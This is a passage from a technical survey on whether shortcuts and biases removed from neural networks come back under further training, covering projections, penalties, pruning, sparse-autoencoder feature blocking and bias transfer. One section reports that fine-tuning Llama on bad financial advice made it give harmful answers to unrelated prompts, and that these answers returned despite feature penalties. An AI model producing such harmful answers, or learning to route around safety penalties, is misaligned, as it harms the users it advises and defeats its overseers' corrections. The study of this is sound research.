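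Fel and colleagues tested a pretrained DINOv2 backbone, both frozen and trainable, on Waterbirds, a standard benchmark made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water scenes. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the background is the artifact. In their version, bird and background matched in all 2,066 training images, so a model could fit the labels using either one. Each test set showed 256 birds on both kinds of background.

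The background direction is the average difference between a bird's activations on land and on water, taken over 64 birds shown once on each. Computing it requires no class labels, but it does require paired images, and few hospitals would have the same image with and without a date stamp.

They compared three ways of deleting the background direction $v$ against seven penalties for relying on it. The deletion methods were plain projection, LEACE and INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the background and projects out the direction it uses. The penalties leave the activations alone and add a term to the training loss that grows when the output depends on $v$. The Gradient penalty, for example, is the squared derivative of the output along $v$. Gradient × Input multiplies that derivative by the activation's component along $v$ before squaring. Shuffle replaces that component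 with another image's and penalizes any change in the output. With a linear head, Gradient and a penalty on the component itself both produce the same updates as a projection when they are very strong, so the two-layer analysis covers them too.

When DINOv2 was frozen, every penalty reached a worst-group accuracy above 95% with a linear head and above 94% with a three-layer head. Projection, LEACE and INLP did about as well, and all of them came close to a model trained on balanced data. So whether the shortcut can return depends more on whether the backbone can change than on which of these methods is used.

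The choice of direction mattered more. In one comparison with a frozen DINOv2 and the Gradient × Input penalty, the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while the weights of a logistic classifier gave about 80%. A direction chosen only to separate land from water as sharply as possible gave 61–63%. Pahde and colleagues argued that a detector's weights also adjust to unrelated variation. A penalty along those weights therefore still lets the head use much of the background signal. This can look like a shortcut returning, although the correction never removed it.

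Fel and colleagues found a similar result in a medical case. They trained linear heads on a frozen chest X-ray model to detect a collapsed lung, using 1,152 radiographs in which every patient with the condition had a chest drain and no other patient did. A drain is the usual treatment, so it predicts the label without being evidence of the disease. Ordinary training reached 33% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 56% for a head trained on balanced data. Deleting the drain direction or penalizing the head along it closed most of that gap.

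Penalizing eight directions did better than penalizing one. A language model chose them by looking at which parts of the X-rays activated 120 internal features of the X-ray model and picking the features that marked tubes or other irrelevant cues. It used no drain labels to choose them, yet some of the resulting heads matched or beat the balanced head. Capturing the shortcut may take several directions because drains enter at different sides and angles, or because other cues, such as electrode leads and printed text, accompany them. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

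### What changes when the backbone can train

When all of DINOv2 was trainable, ordinary training on the same birds gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Applying the penalties to the final representation gave between 93% and 97.7%. Applying them at block 9, in the middle of the network, gave between 85.9% (Gradient × Input) and 93.8% (Shuffle), and all of them beat projection, LEACE and INLP there. In most of these runs, Fel and colleagues recomputed the background direction every 100 steps.

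An experiment that kept the penalty on the original direction $v_0$ shows why the direction needs to be recomputed. The true background direction moved steadily away from $v_0$ during training because the backbone re-encoded the background, as the equations predict. Without any penalty, the direction barely moved.

Worst-group accuracy nevertheless rose during the same run. The background was readable along a direction that the penalty did not cover, but the classifier relied on it much less than after ordinary training. This is probably because the pressure to re-encode the background weakens as the model learns to use the bird, and because the backbone's very low learning rate, one millionth, leaves little time for the shortcut to return. A probe that finds the background again after further fine-tuning is a warning, but only a test on examples where the bird and background conflict can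 measure how much reliance has returned.

A penalty can also cause the backbone to stop encoding the background. Gradient × Input is a product, so training can lower it either by making the head ignore the direction or by shrinking the activations along it. In DINOv2, training mostly shrank the activations, and those for land and water images of each class came to overlap. Under the plain Gradient penalty, they stayed separate. When Fel and colleagues stopped the penalty's gradient from passing through the activation component, the backbone kept the background and the head stopped using it.

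Deletion was sometimes incomplete. In another set of runs with Gradient × Input, probes on DINOv2 still detected the background with an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random water image above a random land image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a ResNet-50 given the same treatment, linear probes could still detect the background throughout.

Unlike a corrected classifier, the classifier in these experiments had not relied on the background before the removal, because the removal was active while DINOv2 learned the bird task. The experiments show how training gets around a removal, but not whether a model that once relied on the shortcut does so sooner than one that never did.

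### Refitting the projection

If the shortcut moves to a new direction, the engineer can find that direction and remove the shortcut again. The result depends on how often the engineer does this.

Fel and colleagues varied how often they recomputed the direction in Waterbirds, using the Gradient × Input penalty on the final representation. When they recomputed it every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% before the first refresh to about 95% after it, and stayed there. When they waited 5,000 steps, the classifier's use of the background grew back between refreshes, and accuracy dipped temporarily after each one. Each refresh removes the regained shortcut, so training can again lower the loss by rebuilding it. The interval between refreshes has to be short compared with the time a rebuild takes, which depends on the learning rate and on how much the shortcut could lower the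 loss.

A full projection is harsher than a penalty, and refitting it can do damage. The rebuilt stamp lies along $Pw$, which the head also uses to detect the lesion, so projecting out the stamp's new direction deletes part of the lesion signal too. A similar overlap appeared in Waterbirds when the researchers refitted LEACE at every step. In a ResNet-50, the cosine between the background direction and the direction that separates the two kinds of bird rose from 0.14 to 0.44, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In DINOv2 it rose from 0.04 to 0.39. Within 20 steps in the ResNet-50, the part of the background signal outside its original direction exceeded the part along it.

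To study refitting over longer runs, Fel and colleagues built a small residual network with one block below the projection and one above it. Its inputs were six real features and one shortcut, all random numbers, and it had to predict a noisy label that depended on all seven. They first trained it without a projection, so that it relied on the shortcut, and then trained it for 6,000 more steps while refitting the projection at various intervals. In the run summarised here, the best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the shortcut and 65.2% without it.

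| Measured late in training | Refit every 20 steps or less often | Refit every 10 steps or more often |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the shortcut's variance that a linear probe recovers | 90–93% | 1.4% or less |
| Accuracy right after a fresh projection | about 50% | 80% |

When the projection was refit infrequently, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the shortcut between refits, which a linear probe could easily detect. A newly fitted projection then reduced accuracy to chance, well below what the real features alone would allow, because it also removed some of those features.

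With frequent refits, the network still used the shortcut, even though the probe found almost nothing. The network's accuracy was within a point of the best possible, which it could not have reached without the shortcut, and a small nonlinear probe recovered 99% of the shortcut's variance from the same activations. Someone who relied on the first probe would have wrongly concluded that the shortcut was gone.

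The 20-step boundary may not hold in general, since the table comes from a single run. In a second experiment with five runs, refitting every 20 steps led first to a linear encoding and then, after 600 to 800 steps, to the nonlinear one. The linear probe's share fell to between 12% and 27%, while a nonlinear probe still recovered about 95%. Without refitting, these networks fully rebuilt a linear encoding within 100 steps.

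### An encoding that a linear probe misses

The nonlinear encoding depends on a property of the ReLU, the standard unit in many networks, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the unit receives the sum of a real feature $u$ and the shortcut $s$. The part of its output that changes sign with $s$ is

$$\tfrac12\big(s + m(u,s)\big), \qquad m(u,s) = \frac{u\,s}{\max(|u|,|s|)}$$

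The projection can remove the first term, which is a linear copy of the shortcut, but it leaves unchanged the second term, which behaves like a product of $u$ and $s$.

Let $u$ be 2 or $-2$ with equal probability, and let $s$ be 1 for a stamp and $-1$ for no stamp.

| Real feature $u$ | Shortcut $s$ | $m(u,s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | 1 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | 1 |

For both stamped and unstamped images, $m$ is $1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time, so no linear probe can separate the two groups from $m$ alone. A later layer that also receives $u$ can separate them, since multiplying $m$ by the sign of $u$ gives $s$.

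Some of this encoding exists in any network whose ReLU units receive the shortcut together with real features. Fel and colleagues found it even in untrained networks. Frequent refitting increases the encoding and trains the block above the projection to decode it.

The linear rebuild is normally faster because the head already reads the right direction. The nonlinear encoding needs a new decoder, and without one training does little to strengthen the encoding, so both develop slowly. But each refit of the projection removes the linear rebuild and leaves the nonlinear encoding intact, so if refits are frequent enough, the model regains the shortcut through the nonlinear encoding instead.

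The model cannot use the encoding without a nonlinear layer above the projection. When Fel and colleagues removed the upper block and refitted the projection every 20 steps, accuracy fell to 50% and stayed there. Each time the model rebuilt the shortcut linearly, it did so along the direction of the real features, so each refit also removed part of those features, until the head had none left to use. For the skin-lesion classifier, placing the projection just before a linear final layer rules out the nonlinear route, but refitting it often while the backbone trains could ruin the classifier.

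DINOv2 showed a similar pattern on real images when LEACE was applied at block 9. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59 for the background, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, a linear probe could read the background again. LEACE had made the average activations for land and water equal, but the activations still spread in different directions around those averages, and the next layers converted that difference back into a linear signal. The background information therefore survived in nonlinear form, but this doesn't establish that DINOv2 used the same product as the small network.

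### Refitting LEACE in a privacy system

The only other study of repeated refitting considered here has a different goal, protecting privacy. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, built a system that compresses an image, sends it over a noisy channel and classifies it at the other end. The receiver should be able to tell, for instance, whether a person is smiling, but not the person's sex. The sensitive attribute takes the place of the artifact, and the system succeeds if nobody can read that attribute from the received signal, whether or not the classifier relies on it.

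One study placed LEACE inside the training loop, with a separate projection for each class, and refitted the projections every five epochs. It compared this with training the network first and then applying a fixed projection with the backbone frozen. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, refitting gave 86.3% accuracy at classifying smiles, against 60.7% for the fixed projection. On FairFace, where the task was to predict gender while hiding race, the accuracies were 75.6% and 52.7%.

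This result is more about how much damage removal does than about whether the removal lasts. The network trained with the projection in the loop could adjust to the projected activations. The fixed projection probably did so much damage because it changed the activations after the layers that use them had finished training. Eid and colleagues also argue that a trainable backbone would route the attribute around a fixed projection, which agrees with the analysis above, but they did not test this, since their fixed projection followed a backbone that had stopped training.

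Refitting the projection also did not remove more information about the person's sex. On CelebA, a linear probe identified sex with 53.8% accuracy after refitting and 50.2% after the fixed projection, which had the advantage of being fitted to the final backbone. When Eid and colleagues switched off every privacy term, including LEACE, a nonlinear attacker reached 55.3%, the same as with the full system. All these figures are below the 58.0% that an attacker could reach by knowing only whether the person was smiling. Compression alone had apparently discarded most of the information about sex, leaving little for the projection to remove or the backbone to rebuild.

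The refit intervals are also hard to compare, because this system trained on about 100,000 images between refits, while Fel and colleagues refitted their small network every 20 steps, or 2,560 examples. The small network's results suggest that the longer interval would favour a linear rebuild over a nonlinear encoding. A probe run just before each refit would have shown whether a linear rebuild took place.

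## How training moves a pruned concept into other units

When a projection has removed the shortcut, further training encodes it along another direction. After unit pruning, further training may restore the same neurons or encode the shortcut in others, depending on which weights the engineer set to zero and whether anything keeps them at zero.

### What pruning does to the gradient

Consider one unit in the skin-lesion classifier. It multiplies its inputs $x$ by incoming weights $a$ and adds $b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot x)$ to the melanoma score, where $b$ is its outgoing weight. If $\delta$ is again the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, gradient descent changes the weights by

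$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot x)\big], \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -\,b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\mathbf{1}_{a \cdot x > 0}\,x\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{a \cdot x > 0}$ equals 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the unit detects date stamps. Its only input is 1 for stamped photographs and 0 for the rest, and $a = 2$. In the new data, half the photographs are stamped melanomas. The pruned classifier gives each of these a 60% probability of melanoma, so $\delta = -0.4$.

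If the engineer zeroes only $b$, the unit still outputs 2 on every stamped photograph. The average in the first equation is $0.5 \times (-0.4) \times 2 = -0.4$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step raises $b$ from 0 to 0.04. The classifier still has its stamp detector and only needs to regrow one weight, which gives it a head start over a control model.

If the engineer zeroes $a$, $b$ and the unit's bias (a constant added to $a \cdot x$), the unit's output is zero, so $b$ gets no gradient. Because $b$ is zero, $a$ gets none either. The unit then stays dead unless the optimiser carries over momentum from earlier training, which can push the weights off zero. If the bias is left positive, the unit has a constant output even when $a = 0$, which lets $b$ grow and then $a$.

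If we zero only $a$ and the bias, whether the unit can recover depends on its type. Training software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, so a ReLU unit stays dead. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that many language models use, has a slope of one half at zero, so $a$ starts to regrow at the first training step.

The engineer can also *mask* the unit by multiplying its output by zero on every pass through the network. Neither weight then receives a gradient, whatever its value. Like a projection, a mask leaves the old weights in place, so the detector works again if someone removes the mask.

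Once the unit is disabled, the shortcut can return only through other units, and the same two equations show which ones. Outgoing weights grow fastest in units that already respond slightly to the stamp. Incoming weights from the stamp grow fastest in units that have a large outgoing weight and are active on stamped photographs. These are mostly units that detect melanoma. The shortcut should therefore move into units that already do something related.

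Pruning methods differ in which weights they zero and whether later training can change them. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, removed the colour red from a small network that reconstructs colours. They zeroed a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, which has the same effect as deleting the unit, and did not train the network afterwards. By the argument above, further training could not have brought the unit back, but they warn that the removal may leave traces elsewhere that help someone recover the concept. Bayasi and colleagues trained only the units they had kept, so the pruned ones could not return. The pruning tool in PyTorch, a widely used training library, multiplies weights by a stored mask, but its command for making the pruning permanent replaces the mask with ordinary zeros, which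 later training can change.

### Pruning location names from a language model

The best-known test of retraining after pruning removes a concept the task needs. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) for three epochs each to tag names in news articles as people, places, organisations or miscellaneous. To find the units tied to place names, they compared each unit's average activation on location words with its average on other words. They ranked all units by the size of the difference, zeroed the weights of the top half and retrained each model on the full tagging task for eight epochs.

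They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of tagged names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. As a baseline, they pruned a random half of DistilGPT2's units. The figures below are averages over three runs and cover all four kinds of name.

| Stage | DistilBERT, location units pruned | DistilGPT2, location units pruned | DistilGPT2, random units pruned |
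|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Two epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Four epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| Eight epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT lost almost all its ability to tag names, but it regained nearly all of it within two epochs of further training. In one run, its F1 score on location names fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and then returned to 0.941. Lo and colleagues got a similar result when they pruned the units tied to names of people.

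The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Pruning the location units lowered the model's score much less than pruning random ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the location units were essential to the task. Lo and colleagues say that recovery was slower after random pruning. The randomly pruned model did score lower after two epochs, but its score had risen by 0.111, compared with 0.069 after concept pruning. DistilGPT2 also ended well above its original score, so the first three epochs had not finished training it, and some of the apparent recovery is just further learning. Training an unpruned model for the same extra epochs would have shown how much.

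The experiment also has no control model in the sense used here. DistilBERT originally reached 0.937 in three epochs, starting from general-purpose pretrained weights that had never been used for tagging. The pruned model reached 0.915 in two epochs with half its units pruned, but this doesn't show that it learned the concept faster than a model new to the task would have.

### Where the concept went

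Lo and colleagues used two measures to follow the concept through retraining. One is *concept saliency*, a unit's place in the ranking described above, scored in groups of 100 and scaled so that the top 100 units get 1. Because the score is a rank, some units always score high, even in a model that barely represents the concept. Saliency therefore shows where the concept is strongest, but not how much of it has returned.

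By this measure, the concept moved to earlier layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of the salient units (those scoring above 0.5), and its fourth layer held 14%. After retraining, the last layer held 9% and the fourth 20%. In GPT-2, which has twice as many layers, the salient units ended up spread fairly evenly. The evidence from DistilGPT2 is weaker because the share of salient units in the unpruned model's last layer was 26% in the concept-pruning experiment but only 7% in the random-pruning experiment.

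*Concept similarity* compares what a unit responds to before and after pruning and retraining. For each unit, Lo and colleagues took the five words that activated it most at each point, averaged their word vectors, and calculated the cosine between the two averages. They counted scores above 0.5 as similar. In DistilBERT, units that had strongly relearned location names tended to have high similarity scores. Lo and colleagues take this to mean that these units were "primed" because they already held related concepts.

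Before retraining, one DistilBERT unit responded most to surnames such as "Wilcox", "Navarro" and "Peterson". After two epochs, its top words included "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague". Another unit had responded to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". It came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", and by the eighth epoch "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were back among its top five. A unit that holds both its original concept and the returned one is harder to prune a second time, because removing the returned concept also removes the original.

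The gradient equations predict this priming, but the measurements support it only loosely. In DistilGPT2, most units had high similarity scores whether or not they had relearned location names, so the scores mainly reflect how little these units changed. In the experiment on people's names, DistilBERT's last two layers had the highest average saliency after retraining (0.80 and 0.87) and the lowest average similarity (0.11 and 0.04). The layers that represented the concept most strongly were therefore the ones whose units had changed most. Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link between saliency and similarity.

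It is also unclear whether the pruned units stayed off. Lo and colleagues set the units' weights to zero once, before retraining, and don't say whether they kept them there. Their diagrams of the retrained network show the pruned units as inactive, and their layer percentages count only unpruned units. But their abstract describes tracking concepts in the pruned units during retraining. If retraining could change the zeroed weights, some of the recovery may have come from pruned units becoming active again.

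### Why location names differ from a date stamp

A model cannot tag place names without representing them. Every location in the retraining data gave the pruned model a large error that only the missing concept could correct, so training pushed the model strongly to rebuild it. Training pushes a model less strongly to rebuild the concept of a date stamp, because the model can often predict the label from the lesion alone.

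Pruning half of a network also differs from the usual correction, which switches off a small number of units. Pruning that much damages far more than the target concept, as the collapse of DistilBERT's overall score shows, and retraining has to repair all of the damage. But a small correction leaves many more units that could take over the shortcut. Planted triggers returned after ANP pruning, which shows that a network can also regain a true shortcut, with far less retraining.

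### Blocking features instead of neurons

Later work has moved from neurons to the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024), people rated the interpretability of randomly chosen features and neurons from 0 to 100, and features averaged 53 while neurons averaged 33.

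*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) used such features to block an unwanted side effect of fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. After one epoch, it gave harmful answers to 40% of unrelated test prompts, up from 0% before fine-tuning. They identified 20 features in layer 20 that they could use to both cause and suppress this behaviour by changing the activations directly. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than its value in the original model.

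After one epoch, a penalty of strength 1,000 cut the rate of harmful answers to 21%. A strength of 100,000 cut it to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. The behaviour came back when training continued. After two epochs at strength 3,000, with a slightly different learning-rate schedule, about 32% of answers were harmful.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then tested whether the layers above the penalty had learned to work around it. They froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the layers below, but the harmful answers still returned. Next, they took the model in which the behaviour had returned and replaced its layer-20 activations with those of the original model for each word it generated. The harmful answers disappeared, although the upper layers were unchanged, so the signal was already present at layer 20 in a form that the penalty did not cover.

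A new search of the same layer found another 20 features that could control the behaviour. When the researchers penalised both sets from the start, the rate of harmful answers stayed lower throughout longer training, though they don't report that it stayed at zero. In the one-epoch runs, harmful answers dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 of the original 20 features. Penalising more features also tended to make the model worse at the task it was being trained on.

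Llama had not shown the behaviour before this training, so the experiment can't show whether a model regains a behaviour faster than it first learned it. Freezing every layer above the penalty did not help, because the layers below could still write the signal along other features. A projection has the same weakness when the backbone can train.

### A case where the shortcut did not return

Marks and colleagues instead froze the language model, the very small Pythia-70M, and trained only a linear classifier on its activations. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the biased training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier learned mostly gender. On balanced biographies, it was 61.9% accurate overall and 24.4% accurate on the worst group.

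Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT, needs no balanced data. It finds the sparse-autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy, and a person inspects the text that activates each one. Of 67 features, they judged 55 irrelevant to the task. For example, they removed a feature that responded to female-related words and promoted "husband" and "née", but kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN". They masked the irrelevant features by setting them to zero on every pass, and retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies. They later repeated the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B.

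| Classifier | Pythia-70M, overall | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-2B, overall | Gemma-2-2B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased biographies | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Gender features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Removed, then retrained on biased biographies | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

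Further training on biased data improved the classifier. In Pythia, the classifier's predictions matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time before the gender shortcut was removed, 54.0% after removal and 52.0% after retraining, where 50% is chance. In Gemma, the removal had also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions, and retraining repaired this without bringing back the shortcut.

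This was possible because the mask stayed in place, so the old features could not become active again, and the language model was frozen, so it could not start encoding gender in other features. The classifier could still have used any remaining traces of gender, since they would have predicted the label, but it did not noticeably do so. The 55 features must therefore have covered most of the gender information that a linear classifier could use. The choice of units mattered. When Marks and colleagues switched off 55 neurons instead, worst-group accuracy in Pythia reached only 41.5%, even though they chose the neurons using the balanced data. The neurons that carried the most gender information were also useful for recognising professions.

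The biographies are an easy test, however, because gender enters through a small set of words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique of the experiment, reports that ten features directly after Pythia's input layer account for most of the effect. Removing only those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3% before retraining, close to the 76.0% from removing all 55, while removing only the other 45 gave 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a new classifier on an early layer gave 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. A person using SHIFT does not need to know about the shortcut in advance, but the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a shortcut that the model computes from many parts of the input.

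Marks and colleagues kept the language model frozen, so their experiment also doesn't show what would happen if it were trained too. The biased biographies would still reward any use of gender, and the early layers could learn to write "she" and "Mrs" into features outside the 55, as Llama's lower layers did with the harmful behaviour.

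## Natural shortcuts: what the pretrained model and the new data each contribute

For a planted trigger, comparison with a clean control network shows how much of the return is new learning. A natural shortcut is harder to trace because it has three possible sources. It may be left over from the biased training because the correction missed part of it, it may come with the pretrained backbone, or the classifier may learn it again because the new photographs have the same bias.

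Suppose three skin-lesion classifiers train on the same new batch of biased photographs, and researchers then test them on clean photographs of benign moles with date stamps added. In this invented example, the stamps lower accuracy by 5 points in a network that started from random weights, by 12 points in one with an ordinary pretrained backbone, and by 30 points in one that was previously trained on biased photographs and then corrected. About 5 of those 30 points come from the new photographs, 7 from pretraining and 18 from the earlier biased training. This split is rough because pretraining also changes how quickly a network learns from new photographs. Without the pretrained network for comparison, the researchers would attribute 25 points to the failed correction instead of 18.

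### What a pretrained backbone brings

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found shortcuts that came from pretraining alone. ImageNet, a standard dataset for pretraining image networks, has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, and networks trained on it respond strongly to round yellow shapes and chain-like patterns. The researchers fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and then pasted one of these patterns over the test images. This heavily skewed the network's predictions, whether they had retrained only the last layer or the whole network. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was unaffected, so the response could not have come from CIFAR-10.

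Newer backbones also encode backgrounds strongly. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from the web. They tested it on UrbanCars, a benchmark in which the background and a second object both correlate with the type of car. Two images of the same type of car on the same kind of background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630 in CLIP's activations. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, nearly as much as changing only the type of car, which lowered it to 0.584. A new classifier on top of CLIP can therefore pick up the background quickly, even if CLIP was never trained on biased data.

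### Biases that survive training on unbiased data

If the new data contain no bias, any reliance that remains must come from earlier training. Salman and colleagues use a linear classifier to show why it can remain. Suppose the classifier already has weights $w$, and training continues on new examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of 0 or 1. With the logistic loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

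$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ turns the classifier's score into a probability. Every step is a multiple of some $x_i$. If a direction $v$ is at right angles to all the new examples, $w \cdot v$ never changes. For example, suppose one input is 1 for photographs with a date stamp and 0 for the rest, and the classifier moves to a hospital whose camera prints no dates. That input is always 0 there, so its weight stays the same however long training continues.

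To test this in deep networks, the researchers added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and kept the correct labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on the result and fine-tuned it on smaller datasets without squares. Then they counted how often adding a square made the network misclassify an image it had got right. On one target dataset after another, this happened more often than in a network pretrained on ImageNet without squares. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning could change all layers, and most other architectures then resisted it better than the ResNet-18. The number of squares in the ImageNet data did not clearly affect how much of the bias survived.

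Next, they added squares evenly across all classes of the target data, giving the network conflicting examples. This corrected the bias when all layers could train, but not fully when the backbone was frozen. Freezing a backbone preserves what it encodes, so it can keep a bias in place as well as protect the removal of one.

Gender was harder to remove than the yellow square. Salman and colleagues trained networks to tell young faces from old ones in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, then fine-tuned them on new photographs for the same task.

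| Photographs | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training, biased | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| First training, unbiased | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Fine-tuning, only women | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Fine-tuning, 20% men | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Fine-tuning, 50% men | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Gender does not predict age in any of the three fine-tuning sets. Yet after fine-tuning on each, the network pretrained on biased data was more sensitive to gender than the one pretrained on unbiased data, even when all layers could train. The gender shortcut probably survived better than the square because the facial cues for age and gender overlap, so a network can't easily discard the gender cues and keep the age cues.

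### How much new data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA to recognise gender, which gave it strong gender features, and trained three control networks, one each for hats, bangs and chubbiness. Then they fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 photographs to detect one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, for example how much more often the network wrongly detected eyebags in men. The gender network ended up no more biased than the controls for seven attributes, but more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags.

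The outcome depended partly on the *correlation level*, the share of women among people with the attribute. It also depended on *salience*, which compares how easily a network learns gender and the attribute when the two always occur together. Wang and Russakovsky ran a regression on 22 observations, with each attribute included once at its natural correlation level and once at 80%. The effect was 2.19 for the correlation level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34). Both intervals are wide but exclude zero. A pretrained gender bias matters more when gender predicts the attribute well in the new data, and when gender is easier to learn than the attribute.

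The number of fine-tuning photographs also matters. The gender network and the control became equally biased at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags. With all 130,000, even a network that started from random weights reached the same accuracy and bias. With enough data, each network learns whatever bias the new photographs contain, regardless of its starting weights, so the networks can become equally biased without the bias disappearing.

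All three factors make the model more likely to relearn the date stamp. Most of the new melanoma photographs have the stamp, it is much easier to see than the signs of cancer, and a clinic may add only a few hundred photographs a year.

Wang and Russakovsky then tested whether a better mix of new data could counteract the bias. They started from a randomly initialised network and four general-purpose pretrained ones. They fixed the correlation level of the test data at 80% for blond hair and 20% for eyebags, so men made up 80% of the people with eyebags. Each fine-tuning set had 1,024 photographs, and its correlation level ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In a second version, they changed the level by reweighting existing photographs instead of collecting new ones. These are the results for eyebags with MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. A negative gap means more false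 positives for men.

| Correlation level in fine-tuning data | AUROC, new photographs | Gap, new photographs | AUROC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths with new photographs and by a quarter with reweighting, with almost no loss of accuracy. The results for blond hair were similar. In COCO, a collection of more varied everyday scenes, a network pretrained to recognise places learned to detect chairs from 5,000 images. Raising the correlation level from 20% to 40% shrank its gap from −0.024 to −0.002 and left its AUROC at 0.84.

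Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow square result, but the gender bias survived even when no layers were frozen. The two studies also started from different networks. Wang and Russakovsky's experiment on the mix of data did not use their gender network, so it doesn't show whether a modest rebalancing could overwrite a deliberately trained bias.

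### Language models with the bias removed first

Unlike these two later studies, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) removed a bias before the further training. Hate-speech detectors often flag harmless sentences that mention a group, such as "I am a Muslim". The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model, on one set of posts while penalizing changes in its prediction when they deleted a word that names a group. They then gave it a new head and fine-tuned the whole model on other posts without the penalty.

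The posts came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The table shows bias on 77,000 template sentences. Bias is the gap between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, summed over the groups, so lower is better.

| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
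| Both, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both, penalty on the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Second dataset only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Penalising the bias during the first training had an effect that partly carried over to the second. The penalty clearly helped when both datasets came from Gab, but when the source changed, it improved on ordinary training by less than the variation between runs. Penalising the bias during the second training worked much better in every case.

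Jin and colleagues explain the partial success with the gradients at the end of the penalised training. The model minimises the classification loss $\ell_c$ plus the penalty, so at the minimum the two gradients cancel:

$$\nabla \ell_c = -\,\alpha\,\nabla \sum_w \phi_w^2$$

Here $\phi_w$ is the change in the prediction when the group word $w$ is deleted, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. If both sides are close to zero, the classification task no longer pulls the model towards group words, and dropping the penalty changes little. If they are large, the penalty was offsetting that pull, and the reliance will return without it. In the corrected RoBERTa, the gradient of $\phi_w$ stayed small throughout the second training. This resembles the condition that Fel and colleagues derived for projections, where a shortcut returns only if the remaining errors are aligned with it.

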